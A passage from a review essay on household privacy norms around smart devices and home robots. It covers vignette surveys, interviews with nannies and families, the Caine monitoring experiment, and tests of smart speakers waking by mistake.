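| Handyperson | 3.6 times |
| Babysitter | 3.2 times |
| Guest | 2.2 times |
| Police, insurers, landlords | No reliable difference |

He and colleagues propose that length of stay could serve as a rough measure of trust, so that a system might remind the owner to withdraw a roommate's access when the roommate moves out. Length of stay does not explain the whole list, though, since a landlord may know a tenant for years and still rank below a babysitter who comes once a month. The researchers' other suggestion fits this case better: the resident has hired the babysitter to help, while a landlord might use the data against the tenant.

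Comfort also varied with the kind of data. On the same −2 to 2 scale, it averaged −0.92 for video and −0.72 for audio, but 0.65 for electricity and heating use. Respondents were much less troubled by a log of when a camera had switched on than by what it had filmed. The device that collected the data made little difference. For example, respondents felt about the same whether a lock or a thermostat revealed that someone was at home.

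### Consent, purpose and other conditions

Consent was the only condition in Apthorpe's survey that produced a positive average acceptability rating for every recipient, from 0.58 to 1.38. The average for intelligence agencies was −1.52 under the least popular condition, so consent could move a rating by more than half the length of the scale. Respondents also found flows to most recipients acceptable in an emergency. They rated flows for advertising or indefinite storage lower than flows with no stated condition.

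This is weak support for the consent screens that companies show at set-up. Apthorpe and colleagues also tested the condition that the device's privacy policy permits the flow, and scores stayed negative for nearly every recipient. In practice, owners often give consent by accepting that policy, so people who approved of flows "with consent" apparently had a better form of consent in mind. One respondent commented in the survey that customers can tick a box to agree to a policy they have not read.

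The team led by He found a similar demand for explicit approval within the household. Of the people who were uneasy about sharing, 51% on average became comfortable if the recipient needed the main user's explicit approval. Of those who had been comfortable, 47% became uncomfortable if the recipient could see the data without that approval. Between roommates, the room the data came from mattered more than approval, and 60% of those who would share with a roommate changed their minds if the device was in a private area. Of the respondents who were comfortable sharing with a spouse, 51% objected to the spouse passing the data on. A spoken promise not to disclose the data reassured only 5.5% of the people who had been uncomfortable, and a legal obligation reassured 22%.

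Respondents imagined that they controlled the system, so their answers show how much an owner wants to decide who sees the household's data, not whether the people in the recordings want to be recorded. The researchers asked respondents who did not want to share audio or video whether it would help if the recipient appeared in the recording. More than 40% of them became comfortable if the recipient was a spouse, a roommate or a caretaker. Many owners seem to accept that appearing in a recording gives someone a claim to see it, but the researchers did not ask whether it also gives them a right to have it deleted.

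The purpose of a flow can matter as much as its recipient. Frik, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Who Cares?*, asked 761 people in the United States about data on bystanders. Each respondent imagined one situation involving one device (a camera, a speaker or a door lock), then rated flows that varied in data format, recipient and purpose. Compared with flows meant to keep people in the home safe, the odds of a more favourable rating were 82% lower for monitoring work, 79% lower for product recommendations, and 50% lower for repairing or improving the device. Helping to investigate a crime was the only purpose rated more favourably than safety, with odds 77% higher.

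Whether respondents were told the purpose of sharing helps explain why the surveys found different attitudes toward giving data to the authorities. In He's survey, only 20% of respondents were comfortable sharing data with the local police when given no reason. Abdi's respondents, on average, accepted police access to camera footage for investigating a crime. Frik's respondents generally disliked sharing data with the government but made an exception for crime. Quoting any of these figures as the public's view of police access without stating the purpose would be misleading.

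### Which detail matters most

In Abdi's regressions, the recipient had the most influence on whether people accepted a data flow, followed by the type of data when the recipient was a person and the conditions when it was an organisation. The recipient also mattered most in the study by He and colleagues, while Frik and colleagues ranked recipient and purpose highest. In Apthorpe's survey, average scores ranged from −1.53 to 1.38 across combinations of recipient and condition, but only from −0.87 to −0.23 across combinations of device and information type.

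Across the surveys, the recipient is one of the strongest influences on whether people accept a data flow, so a rule based only on the device or the type of data would miss a great deal. A finer ranking of influences is less reliable, because the size of each effect depends on which options the researchers listed. A list of recipients that runs from spouses to neighbours is bound to make the recipient look influential, because the two are so different. He et al. left out purpose because it is hard to standardise between people who know each other, so they could not have measured its effect.

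A survey's layout may also affect the ranking. Apthorpe's respondents saw the conditions in a list, which invites comparison, but no one rated more than one device or type of information. This probably made conditions look more important than they would have if each respondent had seen only one condition.

Survey design may also help explain a disagreement about notice. In Apthorpe's survey, telling the owner about a data flow reliably raised its score, although often not enough to make it acceptable. Frik's team varied whether the owner had told the bystander about the device, and how fully, and found no significant effect overall. Each of their respondents saw only one level of disclosure and so had nothing to compare it with. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because each respondent also saw only one device, yet speakers had 43% lower odds of a favourable rating than cameras.

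*Privacy Perceptions in Robot-Assisted Well-Being Coaching* (2025) reports a result consistent with Frik's. People judged scenarios in which a social robot disclosed personal data. Being able to approve or refuse a disclosure made it seem much more appropriate, while information about data collection made little difference on its own. The evidence that notice helps is therefore weaker than the evidence for control, and notice may help mainly when people can act on it.

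The surveys also appear to conflict on anonymity. In Apthorpe's survey, it made a statistically significant difference in fewer than 10% of comparisons. In Abdi's, promising anonymity did almost as well as giving people the right to review and delete data, and better than promising to store the data only as long as necessary. Apthorpe's team ran hundreds of comparisons, each based on a few dozen people, and set a very strict significance threshold to avoid false positives. Only large effects could pass it, so the result does not show that people are indifferent to anonymity.

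### Owners and bystanders

Frik's team assigned each respondent the role of owner or bystander. Bystanders were housemates, overnight guests, Airbnb guests or domestic workers. In the main regression, the two groups did not differ significantly in how they judged the data flows. Both mostly rejected sharing with anyone except the owner but made exceptions for safety and crime.

The roles diverged when the researchers asked directly about the owner's powers. Of those playing owners, 44% thought it acceptable for an owner to share a bystander's data, compared with 25% of those playing bystanders. Twice as many people in the owner role said that bystanders needed no privacy controls at all (12% against 6%). About three quarters of each group accepted a device that stored nothing about bystanders, but people playing owners were more tolerant of every form of storage:

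| What happens to the bystander's data | Acceptable to people playing owners | Acceptable to people playing bystanders |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted once it has served its purpose | 77% | 67% |
| Deleted after one month | 64% | 53% |
| Kept until the bystander asks for deletion | 49% | 39% |
| Kept indefinitely | 10% | 5% |

These results are compatible. Most of the vignettes concerned sharing with companies, governments or the owner's acquaintances, from which neither side gains much. When the owner was the recipient, participants in the owner role accepted a wider range of purposes, including monitoring work. The two sides thus seem to disagree mainly about flows that benefit the owner, and averaging across all recipients hides this.

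Guests were occasionally more accepting than hosts. For example, people playing an overnight guest accepted the use of door-lock data to enforce house rules, while people playing the host did not. Frik and colleagues suggest that guests may feel obliged to accept what their host has installed. They also note that several earlier studies found wider gaps between owners and bystanders.

Part of the reason may be that respondents were role-playing. Someone who imagines being a domestic worker for 15 minutes does not risk losing the job, and probably owns the flat they live in. The survey is better evidence of how far people can take another person's side than of what cleaners and lodgers think.

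### What people want a robot to do

None of these four surveys included a robot. For *Benchmarking LLM Privacy Recognition for Social Robot Decision Making*, Sullivan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used AI models to draft 50 short scenes in which a household robot captures something private, such as a conversation, a document, a screen or a naked person. They weighted features of the scenes, such as the number of people present, based on what 300 Americans reported about their own homes. Another 62 people suggested how the robot should behave.

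The main survey had 450 respondents, all in the United States. Each read three scenes, which gave every scene 27 readers, and answered from the point of view of the characters. They rated how much the scene concerned them on a scale from one to ten, then chose among possible responses by the robot. (The researchers also put the same questions to ten AI models.)

The other surveys built notice, storage and sharing into the question and asked whether the result was acceptable. Here they were the answers, so the survey measured what people would choose:

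- **Notice.** At every level of sensitivity, most people wanted the robot to tell them about the data it had collected and what would happen to it. Support for such protective behaviour rose with sensitivity.
- **Further sensing.** The most common choice was for the robot to switch off its sensors, except in the least sensitive scenes, where people preferred it to carry on as before.
- **Retention.** For most scenes, people wanted the robot to keep only essential data. At sensitivity ratings of nine and ten, they wanted it to keep nothing.
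- **Deletion.** Up to a rating of seven, people generally accepted deletion after a set period. From eight upwards they wanted it immediately.
- **Sharing.** Whatever the sensitivity, people preferred the robot to share data only with users to whom it was directly relevant. This was the strictest option available.

The answers on retention are the most informative because they show people making a trade-off. Respondents would let a robot keep what it needs for its work, within limits that depend on the scene. The answers on notice are harder to interpret. The study's figures imply that respondents chose the more protective option about 87% of the time when there were only two, but the survey gave that option no drawback. In a home, notices about every recording could become tiresome within a day.

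Before reading the scenes, respondents completed a general questionnaire about their attitudes to privacy. A statistical procedure then grouped people with similar answers into clusters. An earlier study with the same questionnaire had found three groups: individualists, indifferents, and advocates, who value privacy for themselves and others. Sullivan and colleagues found only two, with 96% of respondents in the "privacy advocate" cluster and 4% in the indifferent cluster.

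The label applied to 96% of the sample describes the higher-scoring of two clusters, so it doesn't mean that 96% of Americans campaign for privacy. Such an uneven split mainly shows that the sample varied very little. The researchers wonder whether scandals such as Edward Snowden's disclosures of government surveillance have made people more protective since the earlier study. They also acknowledge that their sample may be unusual, or that mentioning a robot at the start may have influenced the answers.

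Their version of contextual integrity differs from Nissenbaum's in its dimensions, which are context, actors, attributes, transmission principles and purposes. They combine subject, sender and recipient under "actors", which they describe by number, age and relationship. Their transmission principle is whether information passes from a human to another human, to a robot or to no one, which Nissenbaum's scheme would classify under recipient. Their scenes can still be realistic, but the results do not show whether the recipient or the condition of transmission made a scene sensitive, and cannot be added to the comparison of the other four surveys.

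Sullivan's team also did not vary whether software or a remote person was controlling the robot, a distinction that matters for machines such as NEO. *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (2026) separates autonomous robots from teleoperated ones in its questionnaire, which also covers the use and storage of data at home.

### What the answers leave open

People do not always act on the preferences they report. Abdi's respondents were more willing to let the assistant's provider use their recordings if they could review or delete them, yet Abdi and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that users rarely do so. The preference may still be sincere, since someone may value a right they seldom use, or never find the menu for it. But a company cannot infer from a survey how many customers would use a deletion button, or how many would stop using a product that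 lacked one.

The surveys also provide little evidence about people outside the United States, where Apthorpe, He, Frik and Sullivan recruited all their respondents. He and colleagues warn that ideas about family differ between cultures, which could change even the strong preference for spouses over everyone else. Frik and colleagues cite research in Jordan, where religious and social norms contribute to tension between domestic workers and the owners of smart homes. *Privacy across the boundary* (2026) studied the perceived risks of voice assistants in China and warns that its findings may not apply elsewhere. Online panels are also younger and better educated than the general population, and probably include few people who rely on a home robot for care.

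The surveys don't clearly show whether or how living with a device changes which data flows people accept. In Apthorpe's sample, people who owned a smart device were slightly more accepting of most flows, by at most 0.17 points, but less accepting of indefinite storage. In Abdi's, people who did not use a voice assistant were slightly more accepting than those who did. Even a consistent difference would be hard to interpret, since owners may get used to their devices or may have bought them because they were already less worried. Researchers would have to question the same people before and after a purchase to separate these explanations.

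*Evaluating Smart Home Device User Responses to their (Un)Confirmed Privacy Expectations* (2026) questioned users about devices in their own homes, which made it more realistic than the vignette surveys. However, the participants had chosen to take part and may have been unusually curious about their data. The questions also covered disclosure in general and left out the recipient, the detail that matters most in the vignette surveys.

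It is also uncertain whether any of these studies measure norms. A respondent who reads "imagine that you are a host" may report a personal preference, as Frik and colleagues acknowledge. *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026), which asked about sharing data with clinicians, relatives and an AI system, describes its results as subjective judgments rather than formal privacy norms. Averages can hide disagreement, since a score near zero may mean that most people don't mind either way or that half the population strongly objects.

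Even a genuine norm, accurately measured, may be unjust. In one of Frik's models, the odds of a favourable rating were about 2.7 times as high when the bystander was a domestic worker rather than a housemate. Employers may have better reasons than housemates to see what a camera recorded, or people may be used to workers having less privacy because workers are rarely able to refuse. The ratings would look the same either way, so choosing between these explanations belongs to Nissenbaum's evaluative stage.

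## Interviews and experiments on being watched at home

Respondents in the survey by Frik and colleagues spent 15 minutes imagining that they were domestic workers. By contrast, an interviewer can talk to someone who has actually worked under an employer's cameras, and an experimenter can observe whether people turn their backs to a camera. These methods reach far fewer people than surveys. Most of the studies described here had 12 to 36 participants, so they are better at showing what people worry about and how they cope than how common a reaction is.

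### What people expect of a robot they might buy

For *Is it always watching?*, Henry Bell and three colleagues at Duke University interviewed 19 Americans in spring 2024, all of whom owned a smart home device and had used a chatbot. The researchers combined the features of five robots sold on Amazon into one description and said they were collecting feedback on it for a robot company, a deception they later disclosed. They then went through seven scenarios. Four varied whom the robot was for (the participant, a child, an older relative or the whole household), and three varied its purpose (education, medical care or therapy). The interviewers did not mention privacy until the last part of the conversation.

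Nearly all the participants brought up privacy themselves, but how much it worried them depended on who would use the robot. Most saw little or no problem in buying one for themselves, and the benefit they mentioned most often was companionship. Most worried about a child using it, however. One mother feared that the camera would catch her daughter changing clothes, and others thought that a robot friend might take the place of real ones. When they imagined sharing the robot with others in the household, about half worried that it would leak their data to those people.

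Most participants were comfortable buying a robot for an elderly relative, since it would provide company and could raise the alarm. A few feared it would coax sensitive information out of an old person. But no participant was over 64, so these are mostly the views of the adult children who would buy the robot.

The participants wanted to know what data the robot collected, why, and who received it. Some asked for a light or sound whenever it was recording. A few wanted to review and delete its recordings, cover its sensors or stop all recording with one button. Parents worried about their children asked for the strictest controls, and one father wanted the robot to request permission before using any picture of his child.

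No participant mentioned certain risks, such as an AI model memorising private details from its training data and repeating them to a stranger. One woman said she had no concerns, then added that the idea was so new that she wouldn't know where to begin. If people don't mention a risk in an interview like this, that is therefore weak evidence that they accept it.

In the medical scenario, one participant thought a robot could be very helpful as long as it stayed within HIPAA, the main American law on the privacy of health records. HIPAA binds health-care providers and insurers, so it would not normally cover a robot that a patient bought in a shop. The researchers call her assumption that the law would apply a common misconception, and their introduction attributes it to participants in general, but they quote only this one person. She may have meant that a medical robot should follow HIPAA's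 rules, which would not be a mistake.

In *It's like a pet... but my pet doesn't collect data about me*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) introduced whole households to a robot. In summer 2025, 36 people from 15 American households came to a laboratory furnished as a living room. They first met Temi, a wheeled robot with a touchscreen, which a researcher in the room openly controlled. They then marked where they would let a robot go on a floor plan of their home, which one member of each household had drawn beforehand. They also discussed situations in which a robot might overhear or reveal something, such as a woman dictating a reminder about a surprise party as the robot rolls past, and designed features to prevent this.

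All of Li's participants worried about a robot's ability to roam, but only a few of Bell's interviewees did. Li's participants had seen a robot move, which may have made the problem more vivid. They had also just used a floor plan to decide which rooms to close to it, an exercise that would make almost anyone think about movement. It is hard to tell how much each of these contributed to the difference.

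Almost every household suggested limiting where or when the robot could operate, but a robot parked outside a closed room could still pick up what people said inside. Some participants disliked having to plan their day around the robot's schedule, which one man described as being "held hostage" at home. One woman said it was strange to have the robot near her even while she watched a film, because she wanted to be alone. Coggins's point about seclusion applies to her, because a promise not to record would not have helped.

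Most participants favoured a separate profile for each user so that housemates could not see one another's reminders and conversations. The robot would need to recognise each user to do this, and most participants suggested face, voice or fingerprint recognition. Keeping information private within the household would then require giving the robot more identifying data. One couple were uneasy about voice recognition until they remembered that Alexa already seemed capable of it, a small example of norms shifting towards what companies already sell.

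### What a robot may tell the family

Levinson, McKinney and colleagues (2024), in *Our business, not the robot's*, studied how parents and children decide together what a home robot may do. They ran workshops at a science museum in Indiana and analysed the answers of six families with children aged seven or older. The families met Haru, an expressive tabletop robot from Honda's research institute, and read stories about it set in a kitchen, a dining room and a child's bedroom. For each thing Haru might do, they stamped "yes" or "no" to say whether it was okay, then answered again after learning which sensors it would use. Parents and children first filled in the booklets separately, then had to agree on joint answers.

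When they answered separately, parents and children agreed on about 18 of the 36 questions, and children said yes significantly more often. When they answered together, their answers differed significantly from the children's original ones but not from the parents'. A company that asks for one "household" privacy setting would therefore probably get the parents' choice, even if the children were present.

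The children had more influence on the final answer in the homework stories than in the bedroom stories. In the homework stories, the final answer matched the child's view 44% of the time and the parent's 38%, compared with 20% and 64% in the bedroom stories. One mother disliked the idea of a robot photographing a child's face to see whether he was confused by his homework. Her daughter thought it was fine if the robot was her own, which in effect specified who would receive the pictures, and the mother agreed after checking that they would go nowhere else.

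In one of the kitchen stories, a girl called Ellie eats an extra cookie and her parents ask Haru about it. Parents objected most clearly to the robot answering. One mother didn't want Haru to be a "tattle tale" and considered the cookie the child's business. Another, whose daughter had been willing to let the robot tell, wanted to hear the truth from her daughter and doubted that a robot's version would be reliable. Asked whether Haru could tell someone else about Ellie's favourite cookie, a girl in another family reasoned that Ellie could tell people herself if she wanted to.

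Besides secrecy, these parents were defending a child's chance to confess. A child who admits to taking a cookie learns to be honest, and her parents learn that they can trust her. If a robot tells them instead, the subject, recipient and type of information, in Nissenbaum's terms, are the same, but only the confession serves family life by teaching honesty and building trust.

Other parents wanted more access. Of the eight households with children in the study by Li and colleagues, six discussed parental controls, and those with older children wanted to be able to review what a child had said to the robot. One mother suggested sending it to the children's rooms to bug or monitor them. Her 11-year-old daughter replied that she would tell it to turn off, and the mother predicted that they would take turns switching it on and off. The difference from the museum families may be partly due to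 the stakes, because it is safe to let a child keep a secret about a stolen cookie, while a conversation with an AI system could be about anything.

Adults had similar fears about one another. A 64-year-old woman in the same study asked how anyone would know whether a housemate had left the robot recording, to watch or listen later to what the others had done all day. Anyone with access to the robot's memory has power over the other people in the home, and a rule that keeps all data inside the house would not change that. The title of a study of adolescents by Levinson, Nippert-Eng and colleagues (2024), *Snitches Get Unplugged*, suggests that teenagers would unplug a robot that informs on them.

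All of this evidence comes from brief encounters with a robot that nobody took home. The museum families had chosen to attend a robotics workshop, and 14 of Li's 15 households included an adult with at least a four-year degree. Parents may also be more principled about tattling when talking to a researcher than when something valuable is missing.

### Working under an employer's cameras

When a device's owner employs a nanny or cleaner, controlling the device also gives the owner control over that person's work. For *Balancing Power Dynamics in Smart Homes* (2022), Bernd, Abu-Salma and colleagues interviewed 25 nannies, babysitters and au pairs in the United States in late 2019. Twenty-two had worked with indoor cameras running, most often in entryways and in children's bedrooms or playrooms. Many saw a camera as at least a possible sign that the parents distrusted them. The workers' opinions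 of a camera often depended on how the parents used the footage and whether the workers expected it to make a critical employer worse.

The nannies objected partly because of their relationship with the parents. They said the job depends on mutual trust more than most jobs do, and a camera can damage that trust even if nobody watches the footage. But social norms and the need for work limited what they could ask for. They worked in someone else's home, where people generally expect the residents to choose the equipment.

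He, Lei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 domestic workers living in Britain about cameras and speakers with AI features for *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron*. Participants distinguished between a camera that recorded them and one that interpreted what they did. Some live-in workers feared that employers would use crying alerts to judge them by how quickly they reached the baby. One described a camera turning to face her while she held a crying child, and said that a worker begins to "act for the camera, not for yourself".

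The same woman had found a former worker's name still stored in an employer's smart speaker, and wondered what it would keep about her after she left. She had no account through which to delete anything. The employer manages the controls Amazon offers, such as automatic deletion after three months, but has little reason to think about them when a nanny leaves. Participants proposed a contract that requires employers to erase recordings of a worker at the end of the job.

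Workers said that agencies often used vague terms in contracts, such as "CCTV", which could cover a camera that also analyses sound, and offered no training on privacy. Some migrant workers feared that if they refused a heavily monitored placement they would lose their visa or be blacklisted. One woman had a camera in her bedroom. After seeing her employer slap a colleague whom the cameras had recorded using a phone, she handed over her own phone as soon as the employer demanded it. At least part of her account may be about a job outside Britain, since the researchers converted the wage in her contract from another currency.

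Some workers also valued the cameras. Footage could show that they had done their job or settle a disagreement with a child. One woman, who worked for a government official in a house with more than 20 cameras, felt completely safe. These benefits depend on whether workers can get the footage, because if only employers can search it, they will tend to produce it when it helps them.

Most of these workers owned such devices in their own homes. Some told visitors where the cameras were or pointed the cameras away from the neighbours. The researchers warn that participants may have presented themselves as victims at work and responsible owners at home, so these accounts are not firm evidence that being watched made them more considerate. The researchers did not interview employers or agencies, or inspect any devices. The interviews are good evidence of how monitoring feels to someone who cannot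 easily refuse it, but much weaker evidence of how often employers abuse it.

### What people do in front of a camera or a robot

In *The effect of monitoring by cameras and robots*, Caine, Šabanović and Carter (2012) observed behaviour directly. They recruited 18 people aged 69 to 88 from a retirement community and brought them one at a time to an Indiana University research house. The researchers asked each participant to name someone who could be their caregiver and to imagine that this person was monitoring them through a device. The participant then had up to 30 minutes to prepare a surprise birthday party for the caregiver, which gave them a harmless secret to keep.

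The researchers randomly assigned six people to each of three devices: a camera on the wall, a robot that stood still, and the same robot following them around under an assistant's control. The robot carried a visible webcam in both cases. The researchers looked for what they called privacy enhancing behaviours. Some people covered the lens, hid flowers behind their backs or walked backwards to hide the message on their shirt from the camera. Others spoke evasively on the phone or moved the party to another room.

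Before and after the session, participants also rated how comfortable they would be doing various things at home, the second time imagining that the device was there.

| Device | People who hid something | Comfort with having sex with a partner | Comfort with drinking alcohol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall camera | 4 of 6 | Fell by 5 points | No change |
| Stationary robot | 1 of 6 | Fell by 4.7 points | Fell by 0.7 points |
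| Mobile robot | 1 of 6 | Fell by 0.5 points | Rose by 1.7 points |

Caine and colleagues had expected the mobile robot to prompt the most hiding, because its movements would remind people that someone was watching. They found the reverse, and reported the difference between the camera and the two robots as significant at p = .057, which is above the usual threshold of .05. The test was also one-sided, so it counted only results in the direction they observed, although they had predicted the opposite. A two-sided test gives about .11. If two fewer people had hidden things from the camera, most of the difference would have disappeared.

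The interviews afterwards suggest some reasons why participants did not hide. Several assumed that the caregiver would not be looking just then, perhaps because she would be on her way over. Others were busy following instructions and said that hiding had never occurred to them. One doubted that the robot was in the right place to see. The robot was a low platform about 40 centimetres across, whereas the camera looked down from near the ceiling. Ignorance of the technology explains less than the researchers expected, since people who met a robot could generally describe what it did, and one compared it to Skype.

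The comfort ratings also show that people's views of monitoring depend on the activity. With a device in the house, participants were less comfortable showering, being intimate and paying bills, but more comfortable exercising, dancing and arguing, perhaps because someone would notice if they fell or became ill. The researchers suggest that sex seemed less of a problem with the mobile robot because people could send it out of the room. Six people per device are too few to test this guess, but it fits with Li's households wanting a place to send a robot.

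The experiment showed that some older people will change what they do at home to keep a secret from a monitoring device. However, it lasted only half an hour and took place in someone else's house, and the viewer was imaginary. Antti Oulasvirta and other researchers at the Helsinki Institute for Information Technology had meanwhile been studying the effects of monitoring over months in people's own homes.

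The Helsinki Privacy Experiment covered ten volunteer households in Finland. According to the press report *Study exposes the negative effects of increasing computerized surveillance* (2012), the researchers installed cameras, microphones, and software that logged the use of computers, smartphones, televisions and DVDs. The twelve participants completed monthly questionnaires and gave interviews after six and twelve months. The researchers tracked participants' stress, anxiety and concerns, and what they did to protect their privacy.

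All but one of the participants reported annoyance, concern, anxiety or even anger because of the surveillance. This is striking because they had volunteered, and people who find cameras intolerable would presumably not have signed up. But the study combined cameras, microphones and a log of everything someone did on a computer, which no product on sale does, so it does not show how much of the reaction a smart speaker alone would have caused. With twelve participants in ten households, it also provides little evidence about how housemates use such recordings against each other.

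### A robot's looks, its operator and its recording light

People may tell a robot more if it looks like a person. *Is it always watching?* cites research in which users disclosed more to chatbots they perceived as humanlike, and a face and body could plausibly strengthen this effect. The Indiana experiment could not test this because its robots had neither a face nor a voice.

*User expectations of privacy in robot assisted therapy* (Henkel, Baugus and colleagues, 2019) includes material from 142 interviews about bullying with children aged 8 to 17. The interviewers used three robots that look different: Nao (a small humanoid) and male and female versions of RoboKind. Such interviews can compare how children respond to each robot. They are a poor guide to behavior at home, though, because a child in a formal interview knows that someone wants the answers, while a guest who confides in a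 robot late at night may not be thinking of an audience.

A robot's appearance may also affect whether people use its privacy controls. Almost all of Li's participants said "please" and "thank you" to Temi. One woman thought she would feel bad about turning off a robot she had become attached to. One man was unsure whether the robot should keep only essential information, because he would be sad if it could not remember small things. An off switch protects people less if they feel unkind using it. Both participants were predicting their feelings after only an hour or two with a robot, but a company that wants both an affectionate companion and a privacy control should test the two together.

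In four online studies, people watched animated videos of a telepresence robot, which lets a distant person look around and talk through it. Their judgments about privacy changed greatly depending on whether the operator was a stranger or a close confidant, even though the robot and its camera were the same. This agrees with the surveys, in which the recipient was one of the strongest influences, and suggests that makers of teleoperated humanoids cannot rely on studies of robots controlled by friends or relatives. However, because the participants only judged videos, the studies do not show how people would behave if a stranger operated a robot in their home.

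The obvious way to keep people from forgetting a camera is a light that shows when it is recording. Most of Li's participants wanted some notice of recording but disagreed about its form. Some found spoken announcements disruptive, while others thought them respectful. One woman liked the robot's face because it reminded her that the machine was always passively listening. About half the households wanted the robot to turn its camera away from the room or tilt it towards the ceiling, so that anyone could see it was not filming.

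Signals that a device has stopped sensing work only if people believe them. Several participants did not really trust that a smart speaker had stopped listening until they unplugged it, and almost all households wanted physical controls, such as lens covers or buttons. A lens cover blocks video without requiring any trust in the software, whereas a dark indicator light is reassuring only if people believe that the software controlling it works as claimed and has not been hacked.

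Information about sensors also had little effect in the workshops by Levinson and colleagues. Explaining how Haru would carry out a task made no significant difference to the answers, although the researchers had expected it to. In Frik's survey, telling bystanders about a device likewise had no significant effect. The explanation did matter in at least one case in the workshops. A mother was ready to accept her son's view that Haru could know that a football needed putting away, but when they learned that the robot would photograph the bedroom to do this, both said no.

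The evidence on indicators, which show the state of a robot's sensors, is mostly about what people say they want. Researchers have compiled sets of lights, sounds and movements that a robot could use for this purpose and assessed how well they communicate it. People have to understand a signal before they can respond to it, but understanding it may not change their behavior, for example by leading them to lower their voices. Testing this would require an experiment that gives people something worth hiding, as Caine and colleagues did, and varies the signal.

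### Getting used to it, or working around it

The Helsinki researchers concluded that people can gradually get used to surveillance even if they oppose it. Most of Li's participants similarly expected their preferences to change as they became familiar with a robot. One couple thought they would eventually stop noticing whether it was capturing financial documents, and a mother thought her family would start to ignore it.

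People can get used to a camera by habituating, which means they stop reacting to it and behave as they did before, or by adapting, which means they change their routine so that the camera catches less. Suppose the cleaner in the hypothetical flat used to phone her sister from the kitchen, but now does so from the stairwell because of the Echo. If a researcher asks her after six months whether the device bothers her, she may well say no, because she no longer makes the kitchen calls that caused her discomfort.

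A questionnaire would probably record the same improvement in both cases, so long-term studies need to measure behaviour as well as feelings. The nanny who said workers act for the camera had clearly not habituated. *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions* (2025), a research review with expert focus groups, raises the possibility that bystanders adapt without knowing it, by behaving in ways they think a potential observer would accept. If so, interviews would miss some of the change even when people answer honestly.

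People may get used to a home camera and still have moments when they notice it again. *Surveillance On/Off* quotes a 64-year-old woman who was sitting on the sofa at home, talking, when she suddenly remembered that a camera was pointing at her. She and the person with her could not work out whether it filmed all the time or only when an alarm went off. They had got used to the camera without ever learning what information it collected, so their months of calm do not show that they accepted that collection.

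People who have habituated to a device no longer take the precautions that their earlier discomfort prompted. A few of Li's participants valued feeling uneasy around the robot because the unease kept them careful. People who have adapted still take precautions, but they are less free at home. In both cases, the absence of complaints does not show that the information flow is appropriate.

### Concern and purchase

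People who express serious privacy concerns often buy the devices anyway. All of Bell's participants owned at least one device, and many were interested in a robot even though nearly all raised privacy problems. Caine and colleagues cite an older experiment with an online shop in which people's disclosures did not match the privacy preferences they had stated earlier.

One explanation is what economists call revealed preference, the idea that choices show what people value more reliably than words do. People give up nothing by telling an interviewer that privacy matters, while a decision to buy involves real money and real benefits. On this view, a buyer has decided that company for an ageing parent matters more than a small or uncertain privacy risk. Similarly, one of Bell's participants did not mind giving up a little data in return for a more personal service. The interviews may also have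 exaggerated the concern. Bell's team cites a study of reactions to YouTube and Bilibili reviews of social home robots, in which only 7% of comments were about privacy.

The other explanation is resignation. People may dislike the data collection but see no way to avoid it, so they might as well have the convenience. A woman in *Is it always watching?* found it terrifying how much Meta, Apple and Google know, but described it as part of the social contract with them. A participant in Li's study did not want to manage all the data a robot would collect. She said that if she bought one, she would know what she was getting into and the company could have the data.

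Her remark fits both explanations. She would be making an informed choice, as revealed preference requires. But her options were to manage the data herself, let the company have it or go without a robot. Nobody offered her one that collected little data. A purchase shows only that a buyer preferred the whole product to the rival products on sale or to buying nothing, not that they approve of each data flow involved.

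Revealed preference also assumes that buyers know what they are choosing. Caine and colleagues suggest that stated attitudes and behaviour may differ because people don't realise what they are revealing or to whom. The woman on the sofa is an example. Ignorance is a third possible explanation, distinct from indifference and resignation. If it is the cause, better information at the right moment should change behaviour. Notice has had weak effects so far, which counts somewhat against this explanation, although most of the evidence comes from hypothetical situations.

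Better evidence would come from offering people the same device with and without a particular data flow, at different prices. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work finding that users would pay a premium for better security, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they do not care. They also cite research in which immediate benefits outweighed privacy concerns for many consumers. Both findings could be true, because people may value privacy, but only modestly. Some of Li's participants would have relaxed their privacy demands if a robot were useful enough, while others could not think of any task that would be worth the loss.

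Both explanations are about the buyer. Bell's participants were much more relaxed about a robot for themselves than about one for a child, so what people buy for themselves is a poor guide to what they would accept for someone else. A nanny's decision to stay in a job is an even poorer guide to her view of the camera, because leaving over it would mean losing her wages and perhaps her visa.

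## Measurements of what devices on the market record and send

To weigh a device's privacy risk, buyers need to know what it does. Manufacturers rarely let outsiders inspect their software, so researchers study what goes into a speaker or a vacuum and what comes out.

### How outsiders test a closed device

Suppose a researcher wants to test the Echo in the hypothetical flat. She can play it speech that does not contain the wake word and count how often its light comes on. She can connect it through her own router and log what it sends. She can open several Amazon accounts, give each a different history with Alexa and compare the adverts they receive. She can also ask Amazon for the data it holds on those accounts, and read its policies. Each method leaves something open:

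| Method | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Playing speech | How often the device wakes by mistake, and for how long | What happens to the audio afterwards |
| Watching network traffic | When data leaves, how much, and for which server | The content, if the device encrypts it |
| Comparing adverts | Whether use of the device changes the adverts | Which company passed on what |
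| Requesting stored data | What the company returns | Whether the answer is complete |
| Reading policies | What the company allows itself to do | What it actually does |

Some researchers also "root" a device, or gain full control of its software, so that they can read its traffic unencrypted. This works only on models they have managed to break into.

### Speakers that wake by mistake

In *When Speakers Are All Ears* (2020), Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues put seven smart speakers in a cabinet and played them 134 hours of dialogue from 12 television series on Netflix. They ran the test twice in the United States and twice in Britain. A camera filmed the speakers' lights, and the researchers checked each activation against the subtitles. They counted a misactivation if the wake word did not appear within 20 seconds before or after the activation.

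In the American tests, the Invoke, a speaker with Microsoft's Cortana assistant, had the most misactivations, with 54. A second-generation Echo Dot set to the wake word "Echo" had 53, and Apple's HomePod had 51. These counts work out to about ten for every 24 hours of television, or one or two in a four-hour evening of viewing. A single viewing would produce fewer, because each count combines two playings and most misactivations did not happen every time. The study's highest rate, 0.95 an hour, was for one device during one series.

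Higher figures from an early version of the study still circulate. CBS News reported between 1.5 and 19 activations per device per day, with some recordings lasting up to 43 seconds. Dubois and colleagues replaced these results in July 2020 after improving their analysis. In the final version, the HomePod stayed activated longest. A quarter of its misactivations lasted at least seven seconds and a tenth lasted at least ten seconds, long enough to record a sentence or two of a cleaner's phone call.

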